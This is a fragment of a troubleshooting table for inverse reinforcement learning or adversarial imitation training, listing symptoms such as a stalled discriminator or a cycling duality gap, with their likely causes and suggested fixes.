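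| Original policy good, new policy poor | A reward that is informative only near the expert's behaviour | Repeat the IRL run with stored runs and policy resets |
| Original policy poor, new policy good | An inner loop that stopped too early | Compare the new policy with held-out demonstrations and keep it if it is closer |
| Discriminator at 50%, but the behaviour looks wrong | A discriminator that has stalled or sees too little | Train a new classifier on whole runs |
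| Old policies outscore the expert | A reward player that has forgotten them | Retrain the reward on stored runs and score the old policies again |
| The two parts of the duality gap keep rising and falling | Cycling | Measure the gap for the average policy and average reward |
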